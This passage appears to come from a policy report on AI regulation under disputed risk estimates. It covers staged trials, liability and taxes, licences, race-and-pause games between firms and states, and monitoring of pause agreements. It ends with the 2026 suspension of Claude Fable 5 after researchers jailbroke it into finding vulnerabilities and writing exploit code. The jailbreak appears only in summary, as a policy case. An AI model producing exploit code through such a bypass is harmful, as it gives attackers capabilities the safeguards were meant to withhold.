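In the example, society's expected gain from each user is −1. The regulator expects harm of 2 per user and the developer expects 0.2. The developer's expected payoff is therefore −1 + (2 − 0.2) = 0.8 per user, so it releases the system to everyone. Liability still helps, because a full release is certain to reveal whether the system is harmful, and a developer that learns it is harmful will withdraw it rather than pay 10 for every sale of 1. This raises the regulator's estimate of the result from −2 to −0.2 per head, which is still worse than a ban.

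To multiply the damages, as in the earlier liability example, the regulator would need to know whether the developer's estimate was 2% or 0.2%, and no multiple would deter a developer that thought harm was impossible.

Alternatively, the regulator could charge in advance for the harm it expects, which is 2 per user in the first period. The developer then loses 1 on each participant, as society does by the regulator's estimate. But the developer is 98% sure that an informative trial would clear the system, while the regulator is 80% sure. The developer therefore values the information more and runs a trial on 24% of people instead of 16%. An extra charge could correct this. If the developer also suffered some of the harm, the tax would need a further correction because the developer underestimates its own losses.

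Both corrections depend on what the developer believes. If the regulator asks for its risk estimate, the developer gains by overstating it. A developer that honestly reports 2% pays the extra charge and expects to make 0.16 per head of population. If it claims to share the regulator's estimate of 20%, it avoids the extra charge, runs the larger trial and expects to make 0.24.

A regulator that can't learn the developer's estimate could still set one tax rate that works well on average. If it thinks the estimate is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, the best rate in the first period is about 2.12 per user. A developer with the 2% estimate then tests on 19% of people, and one with the 20% estimate tests on 13%. The average result is worth 0.158 per head, about 1% less than the ideal, so not knowing the estimate does little harm in this example.

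The larger problem is that the tax is more than twice the product's price. If the developer can pay no more than its revenue, a trial costs it nothing, so it tests on everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues find that limited liability makes trials too large even when the developer and the regulator have the same beliefs.

### Limiting the trial, then deciding

Suppose the regulator lets at most 16% of people use the system in the first period. In the second period, it allows a full release if the system passes the trial and no release otherwise. Whatever its exact risk estimate, the developer would like to sell to more than 16% of people, so it uses its full allowance, and the regulator gets the trial it wants without asking for that estimate.

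Guerreiro and colleagues prove this more generally. If the regulator expects immediate release to do more good than harm, it sets no limit. Otherwise it limits the trial and makes wider release depend on the evidence. The regulator doesn't have to bind itself in advance, because at each stage the rule is what it would choose anyway. A tax could have the same effect if it took all of the developer's revenue whenever the number of users differed from the regulator's target, but it would effectively be a limit.

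The table compares the rules in the example. The values are per person over both periods and leave out who pays the taxes, because the government returns the money to households.

| Rule | Share of people in the first period | Value if the regulator's 20% is right | Value if the developer's 2% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100% | −2.00 | 1.60 |
| Charge for harm that occurs | 100% | −0.20 | 1.78 |
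| Charge for harm the regulator expects | 24% | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Limited trial, then a decision | 16% | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Permanent ban | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The limited trial ranks first in the third column because Guerreiro and colleagues judge every rule by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's estimate is right, the trial yields 1.26 less per head than charging for harm that occurs. The two rules do equally well if the risk is 16%.

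Systems can also harm their own users, for example by exploiting their lack of self-control. People who foresee the harm will pay less for the system, which restrains the developer. If they overlook it, the developer can charge full price and has less reason to hold back. The limited trial still works in that version of the model.

### When a trial is worth running

The result depends heavily on being able to withdraw the system. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a case with no second decision, where the regulator should approve only systems it already expects to do more good than harm. In the example, that means a ban. In a less extreme case, participants keep copies, so the regulator can stop new users but can't cut off existing ones. The best trial then shrinks from 16% of people to about 3%.

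The model also assumes that harm grows with the number of users. That seems reasonable for spam or political polarisation, but one person with the right skills might be able to cause a pandemic. If a single user could do all the damage in the example, even the best trial would be worse than a ban.

A third assumption is that the first few participants reveal the most to the regulator. Suppose instead that the chance of revealing the truth rose in proportion to the size of the trial, so that a trial on 1% of people had a 1% chance and a trial on 2% had a 2% chance. For each participant, society would lose 1 and gain only 0.8 in expected information, so no trial would be worth running. Rare disasters may well fit this pattern, because ordinary users could go for years without triggering one. *Red teaming*, in which experts look for weaknesses, might reveal more with fewer people. The paper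 mentions red teaming but models only beta testing.

Some developers may be more worried about the risk than their regulator is. If such a developer would suffer part of the harm itself, it might run a smaller trial than the regulator wanted, and an upper limit on trial size couldn't make it run a larger one.

### Regulatory sandboxes in practice

Regulatory sandboxes already allow supervised trials. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since copied the idea. Germany and the United States have similar programmes for self-driving cars. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes in which companies can develop and test AI systems for a limited time. In May 2026 the European Commission was still working out the common rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes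 Work?* (2026).

Guerreiro and colleagues see Europe's approach as close to the policy in their model, and they cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as a voluntary trial. They think the American preference for liability makes more sense if developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and the two sides mostly agree.

There is limited evidence that sandboxes work. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) reviews their first decade and finds signs that they help participating companies, but little evidence that they are good policy or that the resulting products benefit anyone else. The usual sandbox relaxes rules for participants and gives them guidance, whereas the regulator in the model restricts a developer that would otherwise release to everyone. A record of helping start-ups is therefore weak evidence about whether a sandbox could contain a dangerous system.

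### If the developer can refuse, relocate or hide results

In the paper, the developer obeys the regulator's orders. The analysis below is this report's own and is about what changes in the same example when the developer has other options.

The developer can't credibly threaten to abandon the system, because it would then earn nothing. Under the 16% limit, it expects to earn 0.55 per head of the home population, with 0.16 from the trial and 0.39 from a later release. A threat to move abroad is more serious. Suppose the developer would lose the home market but could sell freely in a foreign market half its size. It would earn 1.0 there over the two periods, so it will stay only if the trial covers at least 39% of people at home. The regulator prefers any trial below 64% to losing the system, so the zone of agreement runs from 39% to 64%. If a release abroad would also harm people at home,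 the regulator would accept an even larger trial.

The developer's hidden estimate matters again, because a developer that is more confident the trial will clear the system expects to gain more by staying. It therefore has an incentive to pretend to doubt the result to get better terms. If it convinces the regulator that its estimate is 20%, the smallest trial that appears enough to keep it from leaving rises from 39% to 46%.

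The model also assumes that everyone sees the trial's results. If the developer can hide a bad result but can't fake a good one, the rule still works in the example, because the regulator blocks the system unless the trial result is good. Hiding a bad result would help the developer if the system could stay on the market whenever the regulator had no evidence against it. Requiring good evidence still gives the developer a reason to distort the trial, just as it might distort a release test, so the regulator needs an honest trial even though it no longer needs an honest estimate.

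### Limits that move with the evidence

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) also favour limits over ordinary taxes, but for a different reason. In their model, the developer and regulator start from a common prior. The developer then learns privately as it scales up the technology, and it can't undo what it has built. At any given risk estimate, it wants to scale up at least as far as the regulator does. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how fast, so it looks for the rule that does best in the worst case.

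That rule charges the developer a one-off fee and lets it expand up to a hard limit at no extra charge. Suppose the developer bears half of the harm, so it wants to expand whenever the risk is below 20%, while the regulator wants expansion only below 10%. If the developer privately learns that the risk is 25%, it stops by itself, and the regulator would agree. If it learns that the risk is 12%, it continues, although the regulator would want it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism". A developer at 12% would claim to be at 5% if that got it permission to continue, so the regulator can't rely on its word and needs the hard limit to contain the harm.

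Without a hard limit, the regulator does worst when bad news is rare and each stage without a disaster makes the developer more confident. In some versions of the model, the regulator's losses can then be unlimited. These conditions seem plausible for a technology whose main danger is a rare catastrophe. But a hard limit also stops a developer that has correctly learned that the risk is 5%.

As a regulator learns, it can raise or lower the limit, but it should base changes on its own evidence, not on the developer's claims. The 2025 version of *Robust Technology Regulation* calls this policy an "adaptive sandbox" and finds that it also works when the regulator doesn't know the developer's preferences. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) also let the regulator learn simply by waiting. The rule that performs best in the worst case is then a limit on how far the technology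 can expand in each period. It is also the only such rule that the regulator will have no reason to abandon later, which matters if a new government or an impatient public could reopen the decision.

These papers assume a common prior, but a short calculation suggests that the speed limit also works when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. If both interpret new evidence in the same way, a developer whose initial risk estimate is 2% makes the same choices as one that shares the regulator's estimate of 20% but gives harm about a twelfth of its proper weight relative to benefits. *Technology Speed Limits* allows for developers that undervalue harm in this way, so the regulator doesn't need to know whether a developer is optimistic or selfish.

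### Making unsafe providers stay out

A regulator could also design a licence that only a provider with a safe system would want to buy. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies when this is possible for a regulator that can test a system's behaviour but can't see inside it. The provider pays an entry fee, and the value of its licence depends on the test results. In one of the paper's experiments, the fee was 15 and a licence could be worth up to 250. If a licence is worth 250 after a pass and nothing after a failure, a provider whose system has less than a 6% chance of passing expects to lose money and stays out.

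Singh and colleagues prove that a set of licences can keep out every non-compliant provider and attract every compliant one only if the forbidden patterns of test results form a *credal set*. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. So if the rules forbid two systems, they must also forbid a service that switches between them at random.

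Many sensible rules fail this condition. Suppose a rule limits a system's errors to 10% of English speakers and 10% of Spanish speakers. One model has error rates of 0% and 18%, and another has 18% and 0%, so both fail. A service that picks one of them at random for each question has an error rate of 9% for both groups, so it passes. Any checklist on which one failure disqualifies a system can have this problem. The regulator can forbid the mixtures too, but that will exclude some providers that meet the original standard. It could instead set a limit on a weighted average of the scores.

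Whether mixing counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the rule. In the language example, each group gets fewer errors than it would from its worse model. But if one model helps with cyberattacks and the other helps with weapons, a criminal can keep asking until they get the model they need.

The entry fee deters only providers that expect to fail the test, so an optimist with an unsafe system may still pay it. But unlike liability, this scheme tests the system before the provider can earn much from it. The optimist usually loses its fee, and the public relies on the test rather than the provider's judgement.

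### When to overstate the risk and when to understate it

A party can gain by exaggerating the risk or by playing it down, depending on what its stated estimate will be used to decide. The table combines the tax example with the earlier bargaining examples.

| What the stated estimate affects | Developer gains by | Regulator gains by |
|---|---|---|
| Whether and when the developer may release | Understating | Overstating |
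| A tax that corrects for the developer's optimism | Overstating | Not applicable, because its own estimate sets the standard |
| A payment to the developer for waiting | Understating | Understating |
| The price the regulator pays for a promise to cover harm | Overstating | Understating |

A developer that wants payment for waiting understates the risk so that delay seems to cost it more. In the earlier date model, claiming 1% instead of 2% raises the payment from 0.81 to 0.85 and brings the agreed date slightly forward. If the developer is instead selling a promise to pay 1 if harm occurs, it can gain by overstating the risk, which makes the promise seem more expensive to provide. When the parties set the price halfway between their stated estimates, claiming 10% instead of 2% raises the price from 0.11 to 0.15. But if the developer claimed more than the regulator's 20%, there would be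 no price both sides could accept.

The same developer may therefore want to state a low estimate to the licensing office and a high one to the tax office. A regulator can make lying less attractive by using one statement for both purposes, or by asking for an action instead of a number. For example, it could offer the developer 0.05 in exchange for a promise to pay 1 if harm occurs. A developer that believes the risk is 2%, and has the money to pay, should accept. A developer that says 2% but believes 10% would expect to lose money and should refuse.

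## Pauses among rivals who judge the danger differently

A regulator can order a developer to start with a small trial, but rival governments, or developers under different governments, usually have nobody above them who can give such an order. Each can stop only its own project, and whether stopping makes sense depends on what the other will do. Because a rival's risk estimate affects what it will do, that estimate matters even to a party that thinks it is wrong.

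### Two players, two estimates

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models the choice as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Going ahead brings a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage of r to both players. If the risks from two projects add up, a player's payoffs are:

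| | Rival goes ahead | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Hold back | −r | 0 |

Going ahead changes a player's payoff by 1 − r whatever the rival does, so both go ahead if r is below 1. If r is 3/4, each ends up with −1/2, although both could have had 0 by holding back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither had. If r is 1/4, both go ahead and are better off than if neither had. If r is 3/2, each holds back out of self-interest, so they need no agreement.

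Conitzer uses the same r for both players. This report extends the model by giving each player its own r. Each r is an expected loss, which is the player's estimated probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If the harm is ten times as large as the benefit, as in the running example, a player who estimates a 2% probability has an r of 0.2, and one who estimates 20% has an r of 2.

| A player's own r | What it does | What it prefers |
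|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Goes ahead | A race to mutual restraint |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Goes ahead | Mutual restraint to a race |
| Above 1 | Holds back | Mutual restraint to a race |

Suppose one developer has an r of 0.3, its rival has an r of 0.8, and both go ahead. The first expects 0.4 from the race and has no reason to stop. The second expects −0.6, so it would pay up to 0.6 for a joint halt, and the first would accept anything above 0.4. In general, a payment can buy a halt if the two values of r add up to more than 1, because the players' combined expected value from the race is then negative. A very worried player can therefore buy a halt from a confident one. This is similar to the date model with side payments, where only the average estimate mattered. Without payments, both players want a halt only if each has an r above 1/2.

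A payment of 0.5 would also pass the no-betting test, since both developers would gain from the deal at any shared r above 0.75. But the deal would have to be enforced, because once its rival has stopped and paid, the first developer can gain another 0.7 by secretly going ahead.

### When a second project adds no danger

If recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which, then two projects are no more dangerous than one. A player who goes ahead then gets 1 − r whether or not the rival does too.

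Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a duplex that may be built of extremely flammable materials. Both like candles, but if the materials are that flammable, one candle will burn down the whole house. With r at 3/2, neither tenant would light a candle if the other didn't. But if the neighbour is lighting candles anyway, the house is already in danger, so a tenant might as well enjoy some too. The game has two *equilibria*, outcomes in which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. In one, both players hold back, and in the other, both go ahead. Conitzer finds the second outcome crazy, and suggests that people could drift into it by habit, as when tenants who have always lit tiny candles keep lighting candles once only large ones are on sale.

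Players with different estimates of the risk can both end up going ahead even without a habit of doing so. A player whose r is below 1 goes ahead whatever its rival does. The rival then expects 1 − r from going ahead and −r from staying out, so going ahead is better by 1, however large its own r is. If r is 0.2 for one player and 2 for the other, both go ahead and expect 0.8 and −1 respectively. Even if the worried player's r were 50, it would still go ahead, because it would expect −49 from doing so and −50 from staying out.

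A paid halt is also harder to arrange. The worried player with an r of 2 would pay at most 1, because it would also lose its own benefit in a halt, and the confident player wants at least 0.8. When risks add up, the same worried player would stay out even without a deal and would pay up to 2. When they don't, a payment can secure a halt only if the two values of r total more than 2. With values of 0.5 and 1.2, for example, no deal is possible, because the confident player would ask for at least 0.5 and the worried one would offer at most 0.2.

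Even two worried players can end up racing if each suspects that the other is confident. A player should go ahead if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than 1 − 1/r, which is 50% when r is 2 and 90% when r is 10. Telling the rival "we are worried too" may not help much, because a confident player would lose nothing by saying the same. Very worried players are less likely to race, but they too will go ahead once they are nearly sure that the rival won't stop.

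Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. If a second project adds a fraction k of the first one's risk, a worried player joins a racing rival when k × r is below 1. The player with an r of 2 joins if the second project adds less than half as much risk as the first. The players may also disagree about k. A player who expects accidents from careless work will think two projects are nearly twice as dangerous as one, while a player who thinks nobody can control such systems will see little extra danger in a second project. The more pessimistic player could therefore have less reason to stay out of a race that has already begun.

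*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a similar argument about two states already racing for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner. A catastrophe would ruin both states whichever of them caused it, so the harm counts equally against deploying and waiting, and cancels out. The paper describes a "suicide region", in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that a worse catastrophe makes this region larger. It contrasts this with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who model the choice before a race begins and find that restraint can be stable if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the first mover's gain. The findings seem to differ largely because of what each player expects its rival to do by default.

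The paper assumes that both states see the same risk, but the cancellation only requires each state to think its own deployment would be about as dangerous as its rival's. Many developers probably think theirs would be safer. Suppose a developer expects damage of 0.5 if it deploys first and 1.5 if its rival does. Deploying first is then worth 0.5 and coming second is worth −1.5, a difference of 2 instead of 1. So two developers who each think they are the safer one have more reason to race than two who think they are equally dangerous.

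### Keeping pace with safety research

Real developers can slow down, watch what a rival does and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research raises the threshold of safe capability, but more slowly than a firm at full speed raises its own capability. While the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms face a *hazard*, a rate at which disasters occur, and a disaster would end the profits of both. Only the leader's distance above the threshold affects the hazard, so a firm that is behind adds no danger.

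The firms can *race*, developing at full speed forever, or *pace*, keeping the leading capability at or near the threshold. When the firms pace, one that is behind catches up at full speed, while the leader decides when to wait for it. Once they are level at the threshold, they advance together only as fast as safety research does.

To illustrate the choice with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose that a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20% a year, and a rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 10% a year. Safety research moves half as fast as full-speed development, and both firms discount future profits at 15% a year. The hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If two firms start level on the threshold and pace forever, each can expect profits with a present value of 10 times its current yearly profit, whereas the value of racing depends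 on the hazard.

| Hazard per year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Only racing |
| 7% | 8.3 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | Only pacing |

The boundaries between these regions are at hazards of 5% and 10%. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow 5 percentage points faster, so racing is worth the danger only when the hazard is below 5%. The upper boundary is 10% because a firm that speeds up while its rival's speed stays the same gains 10 percentage points of growth.

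Between 5% and 10%, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead stays on the threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the first firm ends up slightly worse off than if it had raced from the start. Above 10%, a leader gains by waiting even if the follower never slows down, because waiting avoids the danger until the follower catches up. Pacing also has to begin before capabilities are too far above the threshold. Otherwise, waiting for safety research sacrifices so much growth and exposes the firms to so much danger that even firms following the pacing strategy continue to race.

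### Firms that place themselves in different regions

The paper assumes that both firms face the same hazard. In one version of its model, the firms' profits can differ, and permanent pacing is possible only if each firm prefers it to a race. This condition can be extended to firms that disagree about the hazard.

If one firm estimates the hazard at 6% and the other at 9%, racing is worth 9.1 to the first and 7.1 to the second. Both values are less than 10, so the firms can pace together indefinitely without agreeing on the hazard. Each stays on the threshold because it expects the other to race if it doesn't. They may never learn who is right, because firms that stay on the threshold aren't exposed to the hazard and so get no evidence from accidents or their absence.

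Suppose one firm estimates the hazard at 3% and the other at 12%. If both estimated 12%, racing would not be an equilibrium strategy, but the first firm believes racing is worth 12.5 to it, so permanent pacing fails. If that firm races from a level start, the second can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the first will set the leading capability anyway. Slowing down would only put the second firm behind, so it races too. As with the flammable house, the firm that sees less danger decides for both. The more worried firm would have more influence if it had a lead, since its own pause would then remove the danger until the rival caught up.

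The firms also have to agree on where the threshold is, which is public knowledge in the model. If one firm thinks safety research is a year further along than its rival thinks it is, that firm could develop at full speed for some time and sincerely say that it was pacing.

Cooperation is even harder when firms can hide their progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers a case in which firms see each other's models only when they are deployed, some time after they are built. During this lag, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that lasts after its rival responds. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is low, and can survive any lag if the hazard is high. For hazards in between, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough.

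How short the lag must be depends on each firm's estimate of the hazard. With the numbers above, a firm that estimates the hazard at 6% would cheat if the lag were longer than about 2.1 years, while a firm that estimates it at 9% would not cheat until the lag reached about 14 years. The lag must therefore be short enough to deter the less worried firm. These periods are long because profits grow slowly in the illustration, and real firms might cheat at much shorter lags. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working within the companies could help by revealing progress before deployment. The more worried firm has a reason to help pay for evaluators at its rival.

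### Why time runs out on a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumed improving its systems, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, partly because it learns from the leader more slowly as the gap closes. The leader would have those 12 months to discover the breach and respond.

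The response time shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats. Both countries keep installing chips, and in the model their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore makes the same progress in less time, taking 8.6 months if it starts after one year of the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two. An inspector who compared only the two countries' best systems would see no change.

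Less time to respond means that the countries need more monitoring. In the paper's example, each country values a kept agreement at 2.5, an unanswered secret advance at 3.2, and a race at 1.0. Waiting while the other advances is worth 0.6. A country caught in time ends up in the race. To deter cheating, the rate at which monitoring finds violations must satisfy

findings per month × months available to respond ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

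This much monitoring gives only a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time, just enough to make cheating no better than keeping the agreement. Preventing a breakout, rather than merely making it unattractive, would require more monitoring.

Each country gains 1.5 from avoiding the race, so it won't spend more than that on monitoring. At the assumed cost, this pays for up to 0.056 findings per month, which deters cheating only if there are at least 6.9 months to respond. The response time falls below that level at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a secret advance, but it would cost the countries more than they gain from the agreement.

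| Case | When the agreement can be supported |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Through month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Through month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Through month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Through month 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | Through month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
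| Higher risk, taken from the scenario behind the model | Months 6.1 to 10.4 |
| Lower risk | Through month 0.1 |

The last two rows show how much the result depends on the assumed danger. In the baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries keep the agreement, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. The underlying scenario is more extreme, with a 2.3% chance after a full 36-month pause and 80% in an immediate race. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would therefore have nothing to fear from being caught, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough. In the lower-risk case, where a race has a 28% chance of ending in catastrophe, the threat is believable immediately, but avoiding a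 race is worth so little that the countries will hardly pay for monitoring.

These dates are illustrations and shouldn't be used to plan a treaty. The paper's figures for the countries' values and monitoring costs aren't based on evidence, and its main risk figures come from one group's judgements. It also assumes that overtaking the leader is decisive, although in its simulation of a secret advance at the start of the pause, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first. The shrinking response time seems more general than the dates, because it follows from growing computing power whenever the systems themselves are frozen.

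In the paper, the two countries have the same chances of catastrophe, although their values and costs may differ. A further extension would let them disagree only about the danger of a race between them, which is 40% in the baseline.

- If the follower puts it at 30%, cheating tempts it more and it will pay less for monitoring. The agreement can be supported for just under six months instead of 18.9.
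- If the leader puts it at 30% instead, the agreement lasts about 12 months, because the leader pays less but the follower is no more tempted than before.
- If the follower puts it at 50%, the agreement lasts about 23 months. If only the leader does, it still ends at month 18.9.
- If the leader puts it above 53%, it won't restart after catching the follower, so the agreement fails from the start.

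A more worried follower helps the agreement in this example, but a very worried leader can't enforce it. Such a leader would benefit from seeming less worried than it is. It could also promise in advance to restart automatically after a violation, but it would then have to carry out a response it considers worse than doing nothing.

### How worried each state has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that halting the development of superintelligence can serve each state's own interest if losing control of the technology would do enough harm. They are replying to critics, who often say that states would be foolish to accept a halt. In the paper's model, which has not been peer reviewed, two states choose once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to, because it takes more care. A racing state that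 wins has a 15% chance of losing control, which harms both states.

The answer depends on the cost of losing control, measured against the benefit of winning safely. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, and with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the paper illustrates, its formulas give two cutoffs:

- If the cost is above 1.6 times the benefit, a state will pause when its rival pauses.
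- If the cost is above 8.9 times the benefit, it will pause even when its rival races.

Below the first cutoff, both states race. Between the two cutoffs, they may both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other. At the higher level of uncertainty, where a small head start or a burst of speed predicts the winner less reliably, the cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Cutting corners then gives a state less of an advantage, so less fear is enough to deter it.

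Roussel and colleagues use the same 15% risk for both states and leave differing beliefs about the cost of losing control to later work. Changing only the 15% would be misleading, because their formulas also use it to set how much speed a state gains by racing. With that speed gain held fixed and each state using its own risk estimate, a state that puts the risk at 20% will pause alongside its rival if the cost is at least 0.9 times the benefit, while for a state that puts it at 2%, the cost must be at least 18 times the benefit.

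Suppose both states think the harm would be 10 times the benefit. The state that estimates a 2% risk races, while the one that estimates a 20% risk pauses, even though pausing leaves it with only an 18% chance of winning. Unlike the tenant with the candles, it doesn't join in, because in this model the danger comes only from the winner, so a careful state that might still win makes the outcome a little safer. This split can occur between equally matched states when their risk estimates differ, whereas with a shared estimate it occurs only if one state is ahead.

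Roussel and colleagues cite surveys, expert statements and new government institutions as signs that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. A pause becomes more plausible if concern rises on both sides. If it rises in only one state, the calculation above suggests that state could end up pausing alone.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last in a series of reports on hardware-enabled guarantees, ask when states would keep an agreement they had already made. The guarantees would come from a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could prove how the chip had been used or stop it from breaking agreed rules. If keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0, the agreement is stable when

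value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first state to cheat wins < 1

When winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state gains from cheating only if it thinks it would have at least a 74% chance of winning. The report also says that if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 divided by the value of winning, the agreement is stable whatever the chance of winning. But its own condition gives a cutoff of 1 minus that fraction. When winning is worth 4, the correct cutoff is 75%, not 25%.

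The report assumes both states face the same chance of catastrophe, but each state can apply the report's condition for cheating using its own estimate. A state that puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% cheats if it expects a chance of winning above 68%, while a state that puts it at 20% cheats only above 83%. Monitoring therefore has to be fast enough to deter the less worried state. If the chips only report their activity, a rival can respond soon after a violation, which keeps the cheating state's chance of winning near 50%. If the chips enforce the rules, cheating is harder, but a state that finds a way around them can pull ahead while its rival's chips remain locked.

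Roughly the same condition describes the decision to join. A leader that expects an 80% chance of winning outside the agreement would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. A leader that put the chance at 2% would need concessions that made the agreement about 18% more valuable to it, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing state could offer some. But even a state that puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% would break the agreement if it thought cheating first would give it a 90% chance of winning.

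## How AI agreements have dealt with disputed risk

People who negotiate over an AI system rarely state a probability of harm in public. In the disputes of 2026, officials and companies just called a flaw serious or minor. But the record often shows what would have happened without a deal and who gave something up, both of which the bargaining models predict. Some of the outcomes weren't agreements, because a government gave an order or a company limited itself.

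### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented dispute concerned a model already on sale. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Three days after the release, the Commerce Department issued its order against foreign users, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time.

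The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. He gave no basis for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's article in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

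Anthropic considered the flaw minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling every model with such a flaw would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later tested other models on the one exploit in Amazon's report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer.

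If that is right, denying foreign intelligence services access to Fable 5 would not have kept this exploit from them. But the finding wouldn't reassure an official who saw the bypass as a sign of worse ones to come. Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, in some model eventually.

Without an agreement, the models would have stayed off "until further notice", with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. Anthropic might have challenged the order, because export-control experts doubted that the rules covered models used remotely, but it chose to comply and negotiate. Its technical staff met officials almost every day, and its co-founder Tom Brown reportedly took over the talks from Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).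 On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

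Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Some of this was work the two sides were already doing, so not all of it should be counted as a concession made for the deal.

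Both sides changed what they would accept, but there is little sign that either changed its risk estimate. Anthropic built the classifier while still maintaining that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It also reports that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers already considered the old safeguards that strong, the promises may have mattered more to Lutnick than the classifier.

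The case fits the date model's prediction about defaults. Once the government could block the AI model, the developer had to offer something to get it back, and it offered services instead of money. The talks also ended quickly, as Yildiz's theory predicts for parties with firm views and no decisive event to wait for.

The pressure to end the shutdown explains the speed of the settlement equally well, though. Anthropic had taken a product away from what it described as hundreds of millions of people, shortly after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, and critics argued that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up. With so much to lose from a longer shutdown, the parties could settle even if they disagreed widely about the risk.

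Politics could also explain the terms. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. A government that wanted more control over Anthropic might have asked for much the same commitments whatever it thought of the jailbreak. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

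### An attempt to agree on a test

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
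- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone else obtain the technique?

A scale like this could serve as the shared test that a contingent term needs. For example, the government might agree in advance to leave a model on sale unless a jailbreak scored above a set level, and the developer might agree to withdraw the model if one did. Anthropic has promised only to start "preliminary mitigations" immediately for the most severe class.

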